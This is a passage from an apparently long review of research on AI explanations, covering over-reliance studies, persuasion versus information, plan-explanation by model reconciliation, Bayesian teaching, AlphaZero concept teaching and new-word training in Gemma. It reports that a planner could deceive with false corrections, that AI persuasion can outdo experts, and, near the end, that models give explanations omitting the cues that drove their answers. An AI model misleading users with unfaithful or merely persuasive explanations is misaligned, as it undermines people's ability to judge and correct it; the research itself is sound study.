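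*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether listeners do better with explanations chosen to help them act. The explanations were directions, which answer "how" and not "why", but the speaker's problem is similar. Fifty people wrote 1,200 messages for 24 maze-like maps, each to help a partner find hidden treasure. The writers could see the whole map and knew that their partner would see only the area nearby.

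A language model then turned each message into a small program of suggested moves and promising areas, and a simulated explorer tried to follow it. The score of a message was

U = −α × (times the explorer needed a new interpretation) − β × (steps on its shortest successful route) + γ × (share of attempts that succeeded)

with positive weights α, β and γ. One low-scoring message was "Proceed as best you can to the top right of the map." A middling one dictated arrow-key presses, while a high-scoring one used landmarks such as walls and wooden boxes, which let a lost reader find the route again.

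Next, 150 new people searched for the treasure with messages of varying quality. Having any message shortened their routes by about 8 steps compared with having none, and each increase in quality, from low to medium to high, saved nearly 4 more. Another group rated high-scoring messages as more helpful. However, some messages that people rated highly did not work for the simulated explorer. These averaged 35 words and often counted out steps, while messages that worked for the explorer but that people did not rate highly averaged 17 words.

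### Feeling, predicting and deciding

Helpfulness ratings and route lengths measure different things. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between a user's satisfaction with an explanation, the user's understanding of the system, and how well the user and system perform together. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand complex things, a bias psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, so an explanation can make people feel they understand more without improving their understanding.

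One set of studies that Mueller, Veinott and colleagues reviewed used a simulated medical diagnosis system. Explanations of single decisions made users more satisfied at the time, while explanations of how the whole system worked affected how well users thought they understood it by the end. Explanations changed trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis.

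Researchers can test understanding more directly by asking users who have read an explanation to predict what the system will do on other inputs. How well they can do this is called simulatability. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured it alongside people's decisions in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added up the results. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and it was either "clear", with its multipliers shown, or a black box.

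The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others guessed what their model would predict for each apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions best. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the eight-feature black box did, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their own estimates followed the model's predictions no more closely, although copying them would have been more accurate on average.

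The last apartment on the list had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and didn't account for the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who could see the multipliers corrected this mistake less than people with a black box did, contrary to what one might expect. A second experiment with 750 people, using ordinary American prices, had the same result.

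The later experiments suggest that information overload was the reason. When people estimated every price before they saw the model, those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the final experiment, a note that an apartment was unusual almost removed the difference between the clear and black-box models. The multipliers had apparently drawn attention away from the apartment. This is weaker evidence against transparency than the first result, although a designer cannot always know in advance which cases need a note. The evidence on mistakes also comes from only two apartments, one of them invented.

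Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a flaw in the studies that seemed to show that an AI's explanations help people make better decisions. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that explained itself. But the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their results.

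Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

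On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when a human expert had written them. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions but not on book reviews, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to see.

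Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for the AI's second choice as well as its first whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed less with the AI's answers in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. Even so, on the LSAT, 63% of the people who saw expert-written adaptive explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence.

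### When checking is cheap

Overreliance means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that users weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of simply agreeing. They doubt that overreliance is an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. An argument about a logic question may take as long to check as the question takes to answer. The explanation then saves no work, and people have little reason to study it.

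Five studies with 731 people used mazes to test when explanations reduce overreliance on AI. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route cut through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route had no detectable effect on overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a lot of work to solve unaided, it reduced overreliance.

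Writing out the same route as directions ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, presumably because following them with a finger is tedious. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw this version. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

In the mazes, every wrong suggestion came with an explanation that visibly broke a rule, such as a line through a wall. Mistakes in most advice are harder to spot. If an AI system wrongly recommends watering a houseplant because its leaves are drooping, the leaves may really be drooping, and a user who checks the reason can still miss the mistake. Making explanations easy to check helps only when they show mistakes in a way the user can recognise.

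*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that help users understand the system and those that push them to consider the evidence themselves. It gives "cognitive forcing" as an example of the second kind, which might involve making users wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which forcing made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also less likely to accept right ones. The participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

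### Informing and persuading

An explanation informs a listener if it leaves her better able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If it only makes her more willing to accept answers, it has persuaded her. Accuracy alone can hide the difference. Suppose that an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p, and that a user accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so

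user's accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

The table applies this formula to invented figures.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | User's accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | If it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Informative explanation | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

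With the better AI, the two explanations look equally good. With the worse one, the persuasive explanation turns out to be worthless.

By Bayes' rule, a convincing explanation should raise a user's confidence in an AI's answer only if the AI's explanations are convincing more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. If its explanations are equally convincing whether it is right or wrong, a convincing one should leave the user's confidence at 80%. If they are convincing 90% of the time when it is right and only 30% when it is wrong, a convincing one should raise her confidence to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06), or about 92%. The first situation is a real danger with language models, because they can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

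Several studies have found that people respond more to fluency than to correctness. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model raised people's confidence in its answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers may also think they understand an explanation because it is easy to read. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations could make users rely more on a language model's answers, while links to sources could help them reject wrong ones. Both explanations and links also made users less willing to ask follow-up questions, which is a drawback if users would discover mistakes by asking.

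*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check an AI's answers against a document. Some participants had only the document, some also had relevant passages from it, and some had an explanation by a language model. Passages and explanations both made checking faster without lowering overall accuracy, but people who read explanations were worse at catching the AI's errors. They also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than other participants did, though they trusted the explanations no more than the others trusted the passages or the document.

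*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that only one of the kinds of explanation it tested led people both to accept more correct answers and to reject more incorrect ones than when they saw the solution alone.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used LSAT questions, as Bansal and colleagues had done.

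| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time. People who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI, while the other groups would have done better by copying it. The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI when it was right and to correct it when it was wrong, so they informed people by the definition above. Participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

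It is not clear why this result differs from that of Bansal and colleagues. One possibility is that their expert wrote a plausible argument for every option, including the wrong ones, whereas a language model's reasoning about a wrong option may contain a mistake that a careful reader can spot. If so, the benefit could shrink as models get better at arguing for whatever answer they give.

Pictures in explanations can also mislead. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises research in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text, and combining a wrong picture with wrong text misled people further. People were more likely to question the AI when the picture and text conflicted. If a system generates both from the same mistaken answer, they won't conflict, so people lose that reason to question the AI.

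None of these explanations was explicitly meant to persuade, but AI systems can be very persuasive when that is the goal. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This makes a user's agreement a poor measure of how good an explanation is. The donation result isn't evidence that anyone became a better judge of the facts, since a donation is neither correct nor incorrect.

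### EQUAS: letting people act on an explanation

Letting people do something with an explanation may help them more than having them only read it. The EQUAS team came to this view over three and a half years. It began with static explanations, in the form of heat maps, sentences and lists of features, for systems that answer questions about pictures. Ferguson and colleagues recall that these explanations helped people estimate a system's overall competence, but had only a slight effect on how well people predicted whether it would get a particular question right.

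In one test, the team studied a system's record and wrote a short guide to the system by hand. They told people to expect correct answers about sports, animals and locations, and wrong ones when the system had to read letters or numbers. They also noted that the system usually got "how many" questions right if the answer was two. People who had the guide in front of them predicted the system's successes 63.9% of the time, compared with 61.4% for people without it, a small but statistically significant difference.

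The team also had people explain things to the system. For 6% of the training images, the team collected maps of the regions that people considered important for a question and trained the system to rely on the same regions. On a test designed to catch systems that guess from the wording of a question, the system's accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 41.2% for earlier methods built on the same base system.

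Later prototypes let a person respond while the system was working. In one, a simulated robot had to follow written directions through a building. The system displayed its five most promising routes, and a person picked the one that best matched the directions. On a measure of how closely a route follows its instructions, the system scored 60.2% alone and 69.0% with a person choosing. Choosing the best available route every time would have scored 84.6%. (Ferguson and colleagues also describe the gain as 9.2% and as 13%, neither of which matches these scores.) The experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of a second opinion, because the person both read the system's plans and corrected its choice.

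Another prototype had to recognise a new type of aircraft from a single picture. Users chose which of five features should count most heavily against a match. Crowd workers picked a feature that improved the detector 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random picks. But their wrong picks hurt performance so much that the average improvement in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, was only 0.006. A further version, still in progress when the team reported it, let users paint the distinguishing parts of an aircraft, such as a wing tip, and refine them by marking good and bad matches in other pictures.

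Ferguson and colleagues conclude that explanations become considerably more useful when people can edit or explore them. Their evidence for this is modest, because the interactive studies were early and found small effects. Users who knew something about how the system worked seemed to do better than crowd workers, and people given more freedom formed their own imperfect picture of the system and acted on it. The team came to think that real collaboration would require a system to track the knowledge it shares with its user, and listed this as the main challenge for explanations that people can act on.

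## Fitting an explanation to the listener's beliefs and vocabulary

A system with an estimate of what a person believes can compute what to tell her. The most fully worked-out method comes from research on planning programs, which search for the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches a goal. These programs need a model of the task that includes the starting facts, the goal, and the conditions, effects and resources used for each possible action. The best plan in the program's model may look foolish to someone with a different model. Earlier planners justified their plans only in terms of their own models, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call a soliloquy in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They propose that the program keep a second model, of what the person believes, and look for the smallest set of corrections to it that would make the plan look best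 to her too.

### A robot takes the long way round

Imagine a hospital robot that has to carry a parcel from the storeroom to a ward. A nurse sees it heading for the basement and asks why. Her model of the task differs from the robot's in four ways: she doesn't know that a ladder is blocking the main corridor, that the robot can't climb a step in the courtyard, that the basement route takes five minutes rather than six, or that the roof garden is closed. The table gives each route's time in minutes.

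| Route | Robot's model | Nurse's model | After she hears about the ladder | After she hears about the ladder and the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | blocked | 2 | blocked | blocked |
| Courtyard | impassable | 3 | 3 | impassable |
| Basement | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The program starts from the nurse's model and tries each correction alone, but none makes the basement the best route. If she hears only about the ladder, for example, she will wonder why the robot isn't crossing the courtyard. The program then tries pairs and stops when it reaches the ladder and the step. It doesn't mention the roof garden, or her mistake about the length of the basement route, because neither affects whether the plan makes sense to her.

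In symbols, let π be the robot's plan, C(π, M) its cost in model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in M. If M_H is the person's model and M_H + E is the same model after a set of corrections E, then E is a complete explanation when

C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

The program looks for the smallest E that satisfies this equation. The later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps the definition but specifies that M_H is the person's estimate of the robot's model. This matters in the courtyard example because the nurse could climb the step herself and is wrong only about what the robot can do.

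Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model. Without this rule, the robot could make its plan look best to the nurse with one false statement, that the basement route takes one minute, instead of the two statements a true explanation needs. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a planner without the rule could deceive people. But the rule does not protect people from the robot's mistakes. If a porter has taken the ladder away since the robot last passed, a successful explanation will replace the nurse's true belief about the corridor with a false one.

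### Short explanations and lasting ones

The shortest explanation may stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a real robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The robot plans to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. A person who knows none of these facts about the robot will see no reason for the tuck, and telling her that the robot must tuck its arm before moving is enough.

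Suppose she later learns that the torso must also be down. She doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it, so the plan now seems to be missing a step. A more durable explanation would have been that the robot must lower its torso before moving and that tucking the arm does this. Nothing else she could learn about the differences between the two models would then make the plan look wrong. This explanation doesn't include the short explanation's statement. To find the shortest such explanation, the program starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of differences it can safely leave unmentioned.

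In tests on standard planning problems, the savings depended on the task. When the two models differed in ten ways, the shortest explanations of plans for stacking blocks or driving a planetary rover had one to three corrections, and the durable ones had one to five. In delivery problems with five differences, even the shortest explanations needed four or five corrections, which saved little or nothing over listing every difference. The search also slowed as the number of differences grew. One block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A quicker approximate version gave only three corrections in two delivery problems that needed five.

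Chakraborti and colleagues ran these tests on simulated people, each created by deleting random conditions and effects from the robot's model. They assumed that each simulated person would accept every correction and could plan as well as the program. A real nurse might need to be told that the basement is the fastest remaining route, even if she could in principle work it out. A follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), calls using a model of the listener a continuing challenge because people have cognitive limits and preferences. There may also be several shortest explanations, and according to a survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some of them more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

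### One wet floor, two explanations

Model reconciliation applies to plans, but *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) defines explanation for any fact. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others.) In the paper's example, Mary, Bob and Tom share a house with a hole in the roof. It rains overnight and the floor gets wet. Bob knows about the hole but missed the rain because he sleeps in a windowless room. Tom came home in the rain but hasn't heard about the hole because he has been away. To explain the wet floor, Mary tells Bob that it rained and tells Tom about the hole.

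Under their definition, a statement α explains a fact β to listener i if, once i has revised her beliefs to take in α, she believes β and her beliefs do not contradict each other. They write this as

Expl(i, α, β) = [α]_i (B_i β ∧ ¬B_i ⊥)

where B_i means "i believes", ⊥ is a contradiction and [α]_i means "after i revises her beliefs by α". Older logical definitions required an explanation to be consistent with what was already in the theory. Here it may conflict with the listener's beliefs, as it does for Tom, who thinks the roof is sound and has to give that up.

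The definition also covers explanations to several people. If Mary speaks to both housemates at once, she has to mention both the rain and the hole. If she wants only Bob to work out that the floor is wet, she can tell them both that it rained. If Bob asks why Tom doesn't know about the floor, she can explain it by another of Tom's beliefs, that the roof has no hole.

The definition suits a listener who does not yet believe the fact being explained. If Bob has already stepped in the puddle, "It's Tuesday" would also count as an explanation, because he would still believe the floor was wet after hearing it. Gärdenfors avoids this problem by considering what the listener would have expected before learning the fact. Shvo and colleagues also leave open how each listener revises beliefs, so that the definition can cover people, neural networks and databases. A working system would need that process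 specified.

People do seem to choose explanations the way Mary does. In *Listener Knowledge Structures Commonsense Explanation*, Machino, Shprints and colleagues (2024) asked people which of an event's several contributing causes was best to mention to a listener, and varied what the listener already knew. A model predicted people's answers well by choosing the explanation that would bring the listener's beliefs closest to the speaker's.

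### Teaching a rule by choosing examples

Some systems follow rules that are hard to put into a sentence, such as how an image classifier tells two breeds of dog apart. A system can then explain itself with examples. Bayesian teaching is a method for choosing them, based on what the listener would infer from each:

P_teacher(examples | rule) ∝ P_listener(rule | examples) × P(examples)

The first term on the right is the probability that the listener would assign to the system's actual rule after seeing the examples, which follows from her prior by Bayes' rule. The second is how likely the teacher was to choose those examples before considering the listener, and it is often the same for every possible set of examples. The formula resembles the speaker model described earlier, with examples in place of sentences.

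Suppose a greenhouse program waters a plant whenever soil moisture falls below 20%. A gardener knows the program uses a threshold and thinks it is 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The program can show her one past case. The last two columns give the probability she would then assign to the right threshold, depending on her prior.

| Case shown | Thresholds still possible | If she thought all four equally likely | If she gave 10% a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each |
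|---|---|---|---|
| Moisture 5%, watered | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Moisture 15%, watered | 20, 30, 40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Moisture 25%, not watered | 10, 20 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Moisture 35%, not watered | 10, 20, 30 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The best single case to show a gardener who favours no particular threshold is the dry-looking plant at 25% that the program left alone. If she is fairly sure the threshold is 10%, the best case is the plant at 15%, because it rules out 10%. Showing her both cases would leave only the right threshold, whatever she believed before.

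*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) tested Bayesian teaching with people who had to predict how an AI would classify images. Examples that the method selected from the AI's training data made their predictions more accurate. The method also predicted which examples would improve people's predictions and which would make them worse.

The same work found that people project their own beliefs onto the AI and expect it to answer as they would. They therefore predicted its classifications better when it was right than when it was wrong. The second gardener might make the same mistake by assuming that the program waits until 10% because she would. To correct that assumption, a system needs to know what the listener would have answered.

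### Where the estimate of the listener comes from

All these methods start from an estimate of the listener's beliefs, and most research on them assumes the estimate is correct. Chakraborti and colleagues say that a robot would have to learn the person's model, but they give it the correct one so that they can concentrate on the search. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) surveys systems that work with people. The surveyed decision aids that supply users with information they lack all implicitly assume that their estimate of the user's model matches the user's actual model.

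A system can build an estimate by asking questions and recording the answers. It can also learn from a person's criticisms of a plan and from the explanations she asks for, and Zahedi and colleagues list systems that do each of these. The nurse's question is evidence about her beliefs, because she probably wouldn't have asked about the basement if she had known the other two routes were closed to the robot.

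*Providing personalized Explanations* (Luo, Studer and Dastani, 2023) describes an explainer that uses the listener's feedback to work out which parts of an explanation she could not follow. An explanation here is a chain of steps from premises to a claim, and a listener understands it if she has a justification for every premise and every step. For example, a child might accept that people should drink water but be unable to justify a step that mentions kidney function. The explainer then updates its beliefs about the listener and tries another chain. Luo and colleagues prove that the listener ends the conversation with a justification for the claim if the explainer is aware of an explanation she can understand.

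Some errors in the estimate do more harm than others. If the robot wrongly assumes the nurse has not heard about the step, it will tell her something she knows and waste a few seconds. If it wrongly assumes she has heard, it will mention only the ladder, and the courtyard will still look faster to her. She may decide that the robot plans badly, or she may trust it and wrongly conclude that something is blocking the courtyard too. A wrong estimate could also make the greenhouse program teach almost nothing. If it assumed that the gardener had no favourite threshold when she was fairly sure of 10%, it would show her the plant at 25%, which would raise her probability for the right threshold only from 0.10 to 0.13. With a better estimate, it would have shown her the plant at 15% and raised the probability to 0.33.

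A system that is unsure what a person believes can consider several possible models of her beliefs and choose an explanation that works for most of them. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest a similar approach when the truth is unknown, using dialogue to narrow down the possibilities. This makes explanations longer, but including an unnecessary clause often does less harm than leaving out a necessary one.

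A language model can adapt to its listener without any of this machinery. Someone who writes "chlorosis" where others would write "yellow leaves" reveals something about what she knows, and the model can adjust its wording to match. It is harder to say how accurately the model estimates what a user knows. One common kind of test gives the model a short story, like the one about the wet floor, and has it say what a character believes. But the story specifies who saw what, and users rarely give such information, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can tell from three messages which fact a user is missing.

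A more direct test would be to have the model predict a user's answers to a quiz, then check whether explanations based on those predictions teach her more than generic ones. A model can persuade a particular listener with arguments that work on most people, without estimating what she believes, so success at persuasion can't replace this test.

### Teaching grandmasters a concept without a name

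In the examples so far, the listener has lacked facts but has had the concepts to understand them, as the nurse knows what a ladder is. A system that has learned by itself may rely on patterns for which people have no concept. If it does, an explanation that uses only concepts they already understand will not be enough.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such patterns in AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that a position has more of the concept if its activations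 lie further in that direction.

To find candidates, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines that its search had considered and rejected. They used only positions in which an earlier and a later version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve something that it had learned late. For each position they solved the problem

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every move t

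where z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the inferior line, and v is the concept's direction. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of v's entries, keeps the concept simple by setting most entries to zero. If a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. As a check, the researchers applied the approach to concepts that people had already labelled. The directions it found separated new positions correctly 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board and 92% of the time for strategic themes, but only about 76% of the time for concepts taken from another chess program, Stockfish.

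Most of the candidates were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students learned more from these positions than from random ones taken from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

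The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from its own games, and tried to reconstruct each concept from the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The filter identifies what is unusual in human games as AlphaZero represents them, so an idea could pass even if players know it but seldom have occasion to use it.

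Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the world's best players, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study reports the scores without names.

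| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

These percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to tempt Black into advancing a pawn near its king, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left a weakness for White to exploit later. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

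Teaching worked less well for a concept that involved giving up material for space. Before studying it, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle, though without seeing all the ideas behind it. After studying it, the same grandmaster rejected the right move in a new puzzle. Other players also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more.

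The results suggest that top players can learn something from such examples, but they are weak evidence that the players learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of players who took both tests without studying AlphaZero's continuations, or who studied its moves in unrelated positions. The new puzzles may have been easier, and the researchers note that difficulty varied. The grandmasters may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as its willingness to give up pieces for activity. In the experiment with the student program, some students trained on random positions, so the researchers could separate learning a concept from picking up general style. A similar comparison with people would have been informative.

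### New words for machine concepts

The researchers and the grandmasters had no shared language for the concepts being taught, so the researchers used puzzles, which players of that strength could generalise from. But the grandmasters never received names for the concepts, and without a name, a player cannot easily ask whether a concept applies to another position or combine it with other ideas.

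Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, and two colleagues propose creating the missing words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a familiar label can mislead. If part of a network responds to positive and negative reviews, researchers may call what it detects "sentiment" and overlook how it differs from the human concept. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what it means. It would also give a useful level of detail, between a list of millions of numbers and a vague remark about the whole system.

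Hewitt and colleagues dispute the objection that existing words are enough because people can describe anything at length. They reply that long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine. Someone who had to describe a house every time she mentioned one could not easily talk about a houseboat or a courthouse. They also dispute the objection that machines will come to share human concepts as they improve. They argue that machines that surpass people are likely to move further from those concepts, since people don't yet know how to do what such machines can do.

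To add a word to a language model, Hewitt and colleagues create a new embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. They place the word in ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training then solves

min over E_w of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

where E_w is the new embedding, x is the request, y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses, and L is a loss that falls as the model comes to favour the chosen response. Every other number in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

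They tried this on Gemma, a small language model from Google. A new word for meeting a length requirement made Gemma much more likely to write the several hundred words required, which the original model never did in the same tests. A new word for variety helped in a game of guessing a number from 1 to 9. The original model nearly always guessed 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding the number within 100 guesses, whereas random guessing would have had a 69% chance within ten. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied more and its chance of success rose sharply.

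These two words taught human concepts to the machine, and only one test went in the other direction. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word to stand for whatever distinguished the high-scoring answers from the low-scoring ones. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma later scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. Gemma refused a request for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe and warned about hazardous ingredients. The refusal fits the low scores that Gemma often gave its own refusals. A person might use such a word to explore what a model rates highly.

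### Using a word and understanding it

Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. They count a new word as a success if it lets people communicate something useful to the machine, such as a request for high-quality but short answers. By that standard, a word could succeed even if the person using it didn't understand it at all.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in a later version of Gemma, using 2,100 examples for each. To find out what each word meant, they asked the model to describe it or list synonyms, although the model had never trained on descriptions of the words. They checked each answer by replacing the new word in the request with the description or synonym and measuring whether the model's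 responses changed in the same way. The table shows how far each moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples.

| Concept behind the word | New word | Model's own description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
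| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked, but a description that steers the model can still misinform a person. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as referring to incomplete or meaningless text, with truncated sentences or random characters. Someone who read this would expect gibberish and might be unprepared for a fluent answer with a false date.

In an earlier, informal trial, one of Gemma's synonyms for its one-sentence word was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 43 sentences to 16. The request also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Two machines can apparently share a use of an English word that English speakers would not recognise, so a person and a machine may mean different things even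 when they communicate successfully in ordinary words.

Neither paper tested whether people understood the new words. The follow-up also prevented the model from producing them, so people could use the words but could not learn from seeing the model use them.

Researchers could test whether someone understands a machine's concept by asking her to sort new cases into those that fit it and those that don't, including some that the nearest human concept would sort differently. They could test simulatability by asking her to predict how the model will respond when the word appears in an unfamiliar request. They could also ask her to use the concept without the machine's help, as the grandmasters had to do with the new puzzles. A person who passed all these tests would understand the concept in a practical sense, even if she could not define it. Under Luo and colleagues' stricter definition, a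 player who picks the right move but can't justify the steps behind it has not understood the explanation.

A further comparison could test whether the word itself helps. Three groups could study the same examples of a concept, one with a new word attached, one with the closest ordinary phrase, and one with no word. If Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim are right, the group given the new word should do best on cases where the human and machine concepts differ. If all three groups did equally well, people would be learning from the examples, and the word would be useful mainly as a short way to give the machine instructions.

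## Whether an explanation reports what the system relies on

An explanation passes on a system's beliefs only if it is faithful. The houseplant system might recommend water for every sick plant but give drooping leaves as its reason. However clear that reason is, it will mislead the owner about what the system would recommend for a sick plant with upright leaves.

A language model can give such a reason without anything like an intention to deceive. It computes an answer by passing the text through many layers of arithmetic. When someone asks why it gave that answer, it runs the same kind of computation again to produce an explanation, and its training favours explanations like the ones people write. People usually explain watering by the state of the leaves or soil, so the model will probably do the same, whatever its first computation depended on. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an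 early demonstration from 2023 by Turpin and colleagues, who added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

### Three sources of explanation

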